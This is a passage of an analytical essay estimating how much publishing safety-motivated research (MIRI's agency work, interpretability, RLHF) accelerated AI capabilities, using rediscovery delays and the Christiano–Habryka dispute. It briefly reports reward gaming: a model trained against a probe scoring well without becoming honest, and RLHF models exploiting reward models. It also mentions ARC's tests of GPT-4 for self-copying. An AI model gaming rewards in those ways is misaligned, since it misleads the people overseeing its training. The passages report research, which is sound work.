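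That is hard to believe of an important idea in AI, and the article gives two reasons for doubt. The chance of rediscovery may rise as related knowledge grows, and important ideas may attract far more rivals than ordinary ones. Hill and Stein's data support the second reason, since the structures involved in races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with about 17 for the others. The low rates are therefore a poor guide to an idea that any frontier laboratory would recognise as valuable, though they may be a better guide to one that looks unpromising until somebody tries it.

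### Missing people and missing ideas

The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians partly isolated for decades, so it offers a rough test of how long a capable community can go without an idea. New Things Under the Sun quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. But when their work reached the West, neither the total number of mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much. Some ideas had been delayed for a very long time, apparently with little effect on the field's overall rate of progress.

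In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6 per cent more. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to confidently rule out no change.

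The newcomers drew on different literature and mostly didn't build on the star's work. They were also especially likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. The study is good evidence that a field can replace an eminent person's output, but it doesn't show that anyone found the particular ideas that person would have had. The newcomers may have found substitutes or pursued something else entirely. The study also gives no direct estimate of $D$, because it measures papers, grants and citations, and because the stars' earlier ideas were already in print when they died.

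In his thread, Wentworth looked for ideas with a large $D$. One of his own suggestions was Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work that Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas, and nobody seemed to have come much closer in the meantime. He also suggested special relativity, but a commenter quoted Einstein's view that it was "ripe for discovery in 1905". The commenter thought general relativity was a better example, because the mathematics was more obscure and the only people who came close had been following Einstein's work.

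Other replies explain why such cases are hard to verify. If Shannon had rivals, they may have been close behind and never got the chance to publish. The clearest evidence comes from discoveries that the field ignored for a long time, such as Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which several scientists rediscovered decades later. But hardly anyone used Mendel's laws in the meantime, so he may not have sped up genetics despite being decades ahead. In the formula, $D$ should therefore start when people begin to use an idea.

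One of the nominations, logical induction, came from AI safety research. Researchers at MIRI published it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. The commenter who nominated it judged that nobody else had been close to discovering it. It has had no obvious effect on the systems that AI companies build, so its $g$ is probably near zero and its timeline shift is negligible, however long others would have taken. The nominations are as selective as the lists of multiples, since people chose discoveries that already had a reputation for being solitary. They make it plausible that some ideas have a very long delay, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

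### Two cases from machine learning

The variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data into a small set of numbers and to generate new data from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted a paper with essentially the same method 27 days later, on 16 January 2014. Both papers solve the problem of training a network that contains a random step by treating the randomness as an extra input. Even if the method had sped up the whole field by 2 per cent, the absence of either team would have delayed the field by only about 13 hours.

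Step-by-step prompting has a messier history. A language model often answers a hard question better if it first writes out its reasoning. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google made the method famous in January 2022 with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In a later version of the paper, adding eight worked examples to the prompt raised the score of PaLM, a very large Google model, on a set of school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 per cent.

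Other people had already found parts of this method. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did arithmetic better when a character in the story worked through it in steps. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described prompts that split a problem into steps in February 2021. In November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues showed that models could do longer calculations if they wrote the intermediate results on a "scratchpad". Nye's team also worked largely at Google, so it doesn't count as fully independent. Still, so many people were approaching the same method that the field would probably have had it within months without the paper by Wei and colleagues.

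It is less clear what the delay would have been for the players' discovery in 2020. They were about a year and a half ahead of the famous paper, but they ran no careful tests and few researchers noticed. Wei and colleagues found that the method helps only in very large models, with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Few groups had access to one in 2020, so an outsider with the right idea might have been unable to show that it mattered.

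### Rediscovery and copying

All of this concerns people who find an idea without help. Copying an idea after somebody has announced it is usually much faster, and people can easily mistake the copying time for $D$.

The spread of reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 is a good example. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1 in competition mathematics, and described how it had trained the model. Within about a week, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the effect of this training on a small scale, using about $30 of computing to train a model to solve a number puzzle.

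OpenAI's lead may have been longer than the four months it took to copy its model. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it announced that the approach worked and that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Its rivals no longer had to wonder whether the method was worth a large investment. DeepSeek might have got there by itself, since in February 2024 it had published a reinforcement learning method that raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from about 47 to 52 per cent. But a five-point gain might not have persuaded anyone to spend heavily on the approach. Without OpenAI's announcement, rivals could have taken six months or two years, and we can't tell which from how quickly they copied it.

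In Hill and Stein's protein data, teams that had not yet deposited their structure when a rival's came out took another 2.13 years on average to release their own, against 0.36 years for teams that had. Here too, the longer figure is a poor estimate of how far behind those teams were, because they had seen the answer and changed their plans. They added more structures to their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and were more likely to use a technique that takes a known structure as a template for working out a similar one. Learning the answer early made part of their work easier, which freed them to do a different project.

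Copying an invention can take a long time, even when people know it is possible. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century, kept his way of making lenses secret, and few other people had the skill to make such lenses. According to a reply in Wentworth's thread, microscopes as powerful as his did not become generally available until many years later. In AI, by contrast, several companies had the chips, staff and base models to try what OpenAI had done.

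Copying a method takes time even when it is public, and the field doesn't benefit until others have adopted it. If adopting a published idea takes a time $c$, the shift from publishing it is closer to $g(D-c)$ than to $gD$. With $g$ at 2 per cent, $D$ at 18 months and $c$ at 4 months, that is about 8 or 9 days instead of 11.

The distinction also affects how much a researcher gains by keeping her method secret. Suppose two other groups each have a 10 per cent chance a year of finding it, and a public demonstration that it works would raise each group's chance to 50 per cent. The demonstration alone would cut the expected delay from five years to one, which would shift the timeline by about 29 days. Publishing the full method, with four months for others to adopt it, would shift the timeline by about 34 days. If she demonstrates the result but withholds the method, she therefore avoids only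 about 5 days of the shift.

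## Ideas the wider field may not be looking for

Barnes's 2021 objection to Christiano is strongest for ideas that hardly anyone outside the safety community was looking for. People who make her argument usually have in mind research on agency (how systems come to pursue goals, plan and model themselves) or interpretability (what happens inside a trained model).

### The argument from agency

Theories of rational agents mostly place the agent outside its environment, the way a chess player sits outside the board. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It would have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others. MIRI calls the problem of describing such systems embedded agency. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that it had been one of the institute's main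 priorities since 2014.

If powerful AI has to be an agent of this sort, somebody at MIRI might find an idea that makes such agents much easier to build. With only two or three groups searching, it might be years before anyone else finds it.

The premise about numbers is only partly true. By 2018 thousands of people were training agents with reinforcement learning, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Soares considered AlphaGo a different case because it reasons about a Go board, not the whole world. That distinction is fair, but it leaves a much narrower set of neglected questions, such as how an agent should reason about its own future decisions.

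The answers also might not help anyone build an agent. Soares suspected that developers could reach human-level AI by trial and error without clear concepts of optimisation, since evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding the process. If he is right, a theory of agency could be essential for safety and still have a $g$ close to zero.

### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

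Several of the reasons had little to do with capabilities. MIRI was in a hurry, and its researchers could work faster if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. Soares compared those ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which were far less useful to other physicists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later developed from them. Researchers had also been shying away from ideas that might turn out to help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where they could have the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

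Soares compared the effect MIRI's results might have on capabilities to that of interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It takes careful thought to invent and never makes a computer faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which can't classify a photograph on its own but was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which sort of result it would get, so it favoured long delays before publishing. Soares added that the possibility of a result like probability theory matters less if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have no time to influence the field.

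He expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to hire people, raise money and get criticism from outsiders. He also noted that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely somebody else was to duplicate the work independently. So even MIRI did not assume that nobody else could come up with its ideas.

There is no public sign that the policy held back an idea with a large effect on capabilities. In its private research, MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand than today's methods, and it said it was not trying to match those methods in speed or efficiency. At the end of 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed.

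Thomas Kwa made the later complaint that MIRI was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security) in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. He worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored, and is now on METR's technical staff, according to METR's page *Thomas Kwa*.

As Kwa described it, the worry was that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a way of thinking that helped with both alignment and capabilities, and that it might spread to OpenAI through other alignment researchers if the team talked to them. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for this worry and should have shared more, because the team was stuck, which suggested that its ideas weren't very dangerous. Kwa also thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so the team could have worked openly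 until it had impressive results and then gone private.

Two details in Kwa's account bear on the rediscovery delay, because in both cases more people were looking in the same places than the argument from agency assumes. When the team finally described its work to Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, Kwa mainly learned that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to leave many easy discoveries. Kwa had also hoped that Soares understood ways for alignment to fail that everyone else neglected, but Christiano's Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them.

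His teammate Jeremy Gillen, however, found the secrecy reasonable. Soares withheld most of the ideas he considered close to capabilities even from the team, so Kwa never heard them. Kwa's account is therefore good evidence about what a few fairly junior people produced in a year, but weak evidence about the ideas Soares kept to himself.

### Who built language-model agents

Developers have since built capable agents, so we can check where the ideas came from. A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose an action, such as a web search, carries it out, and gives the model the result so it can choose the next action.

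In December 2021 Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. They trained it on records of people browsing and on people's preferences between answers. About five weeks later, Google described LaMDA, a chatbot that could consult a search system, a calculator and a translator.

In July 2022 a robotics team at Google published Inner Monologue, a method for describing the results of a robot's actions to a language model in words so that the model could revise its plan. Twelve weeks later, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct. A ReAct agent alternates between writing down a thought, such as what it still needs to find out, and taking an action. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, it had a higher success rate than systems trained by imitation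 or reinforcement learning, by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 points in a simulated online shop. Yao and colleagues drew on step-by-step prompting and on psychologists' work on inner speech.

In February 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published Toolformer, a model that learned to call tools from examples it had largely generated itself. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video-game company, released Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own subtasks. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released the similar BabyAGI within days. Both programs often got stuck, but they made the idea famous.

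Reinforcement learning then made agents much more reliable. OpenAI used it to train the research agent it released in February 2025, and to teach its o3 model when to use tools. OpenAI had already pursued a similar goal in 2016, when it released Universe, a platform for training agents to use ordinary software. *World of Bits* (2017), by Tianlin Shi and colleagues, presented a similar platform for websites. Those early agents started with almost no knowledge of language or the web, so they rarely stumbled on a sequence of clicks that worked. Better language models largely solved that problem.

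None of these steps seems to have depended on MIRI's theory. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Gillen, who described building a toy model of an agent at MIRI in 2023. A colleague noticed that it couldn't plan to gather evidence. Their attempts to fix this led to the problem of an agent that has to model its own future planning, which MIRI had studied for years. Yao and colleagues got an agent to gather evidence by showing a language model three to six examples of someone looking things up. Their method doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Such guarantees were much of the reason MIRI wanted a theory, but companies could sell agents without them.

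Safety researchers did contribute as engineers and testers. WebGPT was partly an attempt to make models more truthful, and Hilton later joined the Alignment Research Center. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, a team there led by Barnes tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The team let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI described this set-up about two weeks before Auto-GPT appeared. It is unclear whether Richards drew on it, but he hardly needed to, since ReAct had been public for nearly six months.

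The steps up to Auto-GPT would plausibly have been rediscovered within a few weeks to six months. The near-duplicates support the lower end, but some of these teams read each other's papers, so the upper end allows for a longer delay. Training agents by reinforcement learning is harder to date. It grew out of the same work as reasoning models such as o1, so a delay of six months to two years is possible there too.

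### What nobody can check

The range for MIRI's unpublished ideas is too wide to be much of an estimate. If an idea was useful and developers have since found it, the delay may have been a year or two. If they still haven't found it, the delay from 2018 is already eight years. With $g$ at 2 per cent, publishing an idea they still haven't found in 2018 would have brought powerful AI forward by about 57 days, before any reduction for the field's later growth. The figure is about 29 days if the idea only became usable with the language models of late 2022, and zero if it would never have helped anyone build better systems.

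Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The public record is also biased, because it omits safety researchers who find something useful for capabilities and keep quiet. Published work alone will therefore make safety researchers seem less original than they are. But if somebody claims years later to have had the idea first, outsiders can't check that either. Researchers could fix this with little effort by leaving dated, sealed notes with a trusted third party, to be opened once somebody else publishes the same result. The dates on the notes would be similar to the deposit dates that Hill and Stein used for proteins.

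A reply to the forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023) proposes that if an idea is true and people must discover it to build powerful AI, the researcher can wait until somebody else publishes it, and only then discuss the safety work that depends on it. This rule works best when the delay is moderate. Waiting gains almost nothing if others are a month behind, and if they are five years behind, it avoids a larger speedup but also holds up the dependent safety work for five years.

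### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability researchers publish more, so we can follow one of their ideas into systems built for performance. In March 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts what came after it. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely when "Harry" appears again. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Their evidence was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

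Induction heads rely on attention, the operation that lets a language model compare each word with all the earlier ones. The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary, cost much less on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, set out to find out why. They tested small two-layer models on two puzzles. In the induction puzzle, the model must repeat whatever followed a special symbol earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number that belongs to a particular letter. These were the percentages of correct answers:

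| Type of layer | Induction puzzle | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 100 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78 |
| Random guessing | 5 | 25 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two existing state-space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, were bad at remembering what came after a particular word and at comparing words across a text. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. It combines a short-term memory of the latest words with a long-term memory, and compares words by multiplying the memories' outputs by other signals from the input.

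The improvement carried over to ordinary English. On a collection of web pages, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a standard model with attention and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) then generalised H3. The researchers again used recall and induction puzzles, which they credited to interpretability research. In their largest language-model comparison, at 335 million parameters, Hyena matched the standard model with 20 per cent less computing. It also ran about 100 times faster than optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

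So interpretability research did influence the design of both architectures, but they may not have come much later without it, because the recall puzzle was much older. Alex Graves and colleagues had used associative recall to test a neural network with an external memory in 2014, and Jimmy Ba and colleagues used letter-and-number pairs much like those above in 2016. *Zoology* (2023) traces the study of associative recall back to 1969. With the recall puzzle alone, Fu and colleagues would have seen existing layers score 78 and 86 per cent while attention scored 100. The induction puzzle made the failure far more obvious, and the work on induction heads gave them a reason to think that such puzzles matter for real language. Both contributions were real, but people who were already trying to match attention's performance could probably have managed without them.

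The contribution looks even smaller in the results for hybrids. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers, which used nothing from the induction-head work, had a perplexity of 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid. Much of the speed in the H3 paper came from a better way of running the calculations on a chip, which did not draw on interpretability either.

Opinions of the case in 2023 were mostly dismissive. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), apparently the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, acknowledged that people had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The commenter expected little from H3 because almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping at larger scales.

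Designs based on H3 have lasted longer than that suggests. In December 2023 Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu published Mamba, which reused part of the H3 design. They tested it on an induction puzzle. AI21 Labs built Mamba into its Jamba model in 2024, and IBM used a later version in Granite 4.0 in 2025. Both models also used ordinary attention. Neither was the strongest model of its time, and the frontier companies rarely describe their architectures, so it is hard to say how far the influence went.

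There were other routes to H3. In 2021 Imanol Schlag and colleagues used their own test of retrieving stored values to improve a form of attention that needs less compute. They started from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on neural memory from the early 1990s. A rediscovery delay of zero to twelve months therefore seems plausible for the step from induction heads to H3. If H3 and its descendants raised the field's rate of progress by 0.5 per cent, which may be generous, a six-month delay shifts the timeline by about 22 hours.

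Others might have taken longer to make the finding about induction heads, perhaps one to three years, because few groups were studying the inner workings of models in such detail. But the shift depends on the shorter delay, because engineers could use the older puzzle instead.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Marius Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) partly because of alarm about H3. They described three ways in which such research could advance capabilities. First, an attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case. Second, a finding might give somebody the idea for a better system. The designers of two recent architectures had confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation. Third, the tools might let engineers improve models faster, because they could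 see what a model had learned without waiting for its behaviour to change.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability had led to very few capability gains apart from those two papers. This didn't reassure them much, because interpretability had done little for alignment either, and they expected better tools to help with both. They also thought a few findings would have most of the effect. For example, understanding superposition, the way a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, might cut the computing power language models need tenfold. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, that would equal about two years of algorithmic progress.

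They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. The people they consulted disagreed about how much work would fall into the first group. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought secrecy would do more harm than most findings could. Lucius Bushnaq thought alignment requires understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably make models far more capable. He saw no reason to think current designs, which people had found largely by guesswork, were close to the best possible.

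Soares had called for less open research a few weeks earlier in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He still supported interpretability, but thought that researchers who learned enough to advance AI capabilities should stop publishing those findings and share them only with people who had promised not to use them for that purpose. He accepted that this would slow the research, and said he mainly wanted people to keep discussing the trade-off. Neither he nor Hobbhahn and Chan estimated how long others would take to make the same discoveries, which determines how much time secrecy would gain.

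Other engineers have used interpretability without help from safety researchers. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each layer of a leading image classifier responded to. They noticed that the first layers missed a lot of detail, so they gave those layers smaller, more closely spaced filters, which made the classifier more accurate.

### Interpretability as a training tool

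By 2026 several groups were using interpretability during training, the third of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes. Many relied on sparse autoencoders. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, an engineer builds one by recording the activity in one layer of a model over many texts, then training a second network to reconstruct that activity from a small number of "features". Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Python code or the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers can change a model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down.

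*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such features to compare two training runs in the board game Diplomacy, one successful and one that stopped improving. The rewards of the two runs looked alike until step 9, but the features differed from step 6. An engineer who noticed the difference could stop a bad run earlier and save computing time. But the comparison covered only one pair of runs, and the researchers already knew which had failed. Most of the signal came from a single feature, which tracked whether the model correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game, so an ordinary log of tool calls might have given the same warning.

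*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct use. The researchers trained simple detectors, called probes, to predict from a model's internal features whether its factual claims were correct. They then used the probes' output as the reward for training a model to make correct claims. This could extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks where checking every answer takes a lot of work. But as Hobbhahn and Chan had warned, a model trained against a probe may learn to score well on it without becoming more honest. The researchers kept the probes very simple partly to limit this risk.

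*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tests a range of interpretability tools for filtering training data, adjusting rewards and steering a model during training. The researchers built each tool to recognise a particular style of response, using 1,680 generated prompts per style. The tools give developers finer control over what a model learns, which is useful for safety and for products. Control over style still falls short of a general gain in ability, so $g$ is probably small so far.

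These papers appeared within about five months of each other, which suggests that without one of the teams, the general approach would have arrived a few months to a year later. Two groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and one at Anthropic, also published work on the tools, sparse autoencoders for language models, about three weeks apart in autumn 2023.

But both of those groups came from the safety community, so the three weeks only show how replaceable each was while the other existed. If no safety researcher had worked on the problem, the delay would have depended on outsiders, and one to three years is plausible. Zeyu Yun, Yann LeCun and colleagues had already published work using a closely related method on a language model in 2021, which limits the delay. But few people followed it up, and somebody still had to see that the method was worth scaling up.

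## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

RLHF has had a large effect on commercial AI because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whereas interpretability has had little visible effect so far. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and two people who disagreed about its consequences estimated the speed-up in weeks.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that has had only its initial training continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Its developers want an answer, but nobody can write down a formula that measures how good an answer is, so RLHF trains the model using people's judgements instead.

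The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If $A$ is one point ahead, it is 73 per cent, and if two points ahead, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula dates from 1952 and is much like the one used for chess players' Elo ratings.

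In the last step, the language model writes a great many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, the language model may find answers that score well although people would dislike them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and maximise the average of

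$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model in training closer to the original.

The reward model is what makes this affordable. People can make tens of thousands of comparisons, but reinforcement learning may need millions of scores.

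### Who developed it, and who was close

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which it is unclear how to score with a hand-written rule. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did. The motive was partly safety. Systems trained on a simple hand-written score often maximise it without doing what people wanted, and Christiano and colleagues connected this with the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives.

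"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and doesn't claim to have invented learning from preferences. It says its algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group studied much simpler problems, with hand-coded features, and asked people to compare whole runs rather than short clips. By using clips, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human effort.

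Somebody else would probably have scaled up the idea fairly soon. In September 2017, about three and a half months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Garrett Warnell and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas published Deep TAMER, which trained a deep network to play Atari bowling from live human feedback. Deep TAMER used scores instead of comparisons and extended an older line of work at Texas.

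In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a defence of his own work, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He saw RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers that are too hard to judge alone.

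He wanted a version for language models by the middle of 2018. In 2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype on an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and hoped to move on from RLHF to debates between AI systems, started a larger team in 2018. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues published the team's first results on 18 September 2019. They had used people's comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a particular style and to summarise articles.

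Fifteen days earlier, Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly in Darmstadt, had posted a paper on generating summaries. They trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings and used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that it scored higher. A Heidelberg group had done something similar for machine translation in 2018. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT trained a chatbot on signs that users were enjoying the conversation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. None of these groups was mainly trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

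So for language, the basic method had a rediscovery delay close to zero. Unlike these groups, OpenAI had large models and a team that kept working on the method for years. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a model to write summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to those written by the posters. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to apply the method to OpenAI's products, which produced InstructGPT in January 2022. InstructGPT learned from examples written by about 40 contractors, and then from their rankings of its answers to some 33,000 prompts.

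*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post published shortly afterwards, called InstructGPT the culmination of the earlier papers. It predicted that even people who care only about capabilities would be interested, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. John Schulman, who led its development, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that it grew out of WebGPT, because people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions. It used GPT-3.5, which had finished training early in 2022. Schulman also found that chat gave the contractors a clearer job. They struggled to say what a helpful completion of a text would be, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk.

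### The dispute of January 2023

Christiano published his defence of RLHF less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that the method did little for companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and other improvised fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then others would be more likely to develop it. He also repeated his 2021 argument about safety researchers' small share of the field.

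Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He considered these effects equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited most of that to RLHF. He also did not think others would inevitably have developed RLHF. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he did not count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

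The gap was in fact about two and a half years, which makes the absence of competitors more striking. But the claim about other laboratories was wrong as stated. In March 2022 DeepMind described a model it had trained with RLHF to support its answers with quotations, and that September it described Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with RLHF. Habryka could have answered that DeepMind wasn't independent either, because it had taken part in the 2017 paper and Irving, who worked on both systems, had since moved there from OpenAI.

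Google is a better test of his argument. Its LaMDA chatbot generated several candidate answers, scored them with a model trained on people's ratings, and showed the user the highest-scoring one. This method used human judgements and learned scores, but not reinforcement learning. Google had it in 2021 and still didn't release LaMDA as a widely available product before ChatGPT, so the lack of reinforcement learning was probably not what delayed the release.

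Christiano replied mainly that ChatGPT had become popular because ordinary users could talk to it directly, it was easy to try, and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He also pointed to capability gains between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by imitation on good dialogues. On whether others would have done the same work, he said that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good.

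Habryka was unimpressed by the example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if somebody had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to commercial products. (Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment.) Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, since Schulman wants to make useful things. Habryka also thought good training dialogues would have been much harder to produce than Christiano assumed, particularly if the chatbot had to avoid saying anything scandalous, the main problem with earlier chatbots.

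### How much investment ChatGPT caused

The $10 billion figure was less contentious than it looked. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that products accounted for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. To account for $10 billion, ChatGPT needed to explain 8 to 20 per cent of the product-related variation, and he thought it plausibly did.

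Christiano was thinking of a much narrower kind of investment. He had complained that if every important event in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than total investment. On reflection he conceded part of the point, because independent effects don't simply add up. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion. Another commenter added that if a company needed both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company.

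On Habryka's broad definition, Christiano accepted an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that a permanent increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that an increase lasting one year would bring it forward by less than a week. He estimated the overall effect of ChatGPT's release at 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated it at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly to AGI, and he gave some probability to a much larger effect through competition between companies.

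We can roughly reproduce the difference. If investment rises by 2 to 5 per cent for a year, and a 1 per cent rise in investment speeds up progress by 0.4 per cent (an illustrative figure), powerful AI arrives 3 to 7 days sooner. Applying Habryka's multiplier gives about 9 to 37 days. The speedup reaches 8 weeks only if the extra investment lasts more than a year or the competition has a large effect.

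A few days after these estimates, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Habryka then raised his estimate of its impact by 50 per cent. Spending on chips also suggests that the $10 billion figure was not too high. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next.

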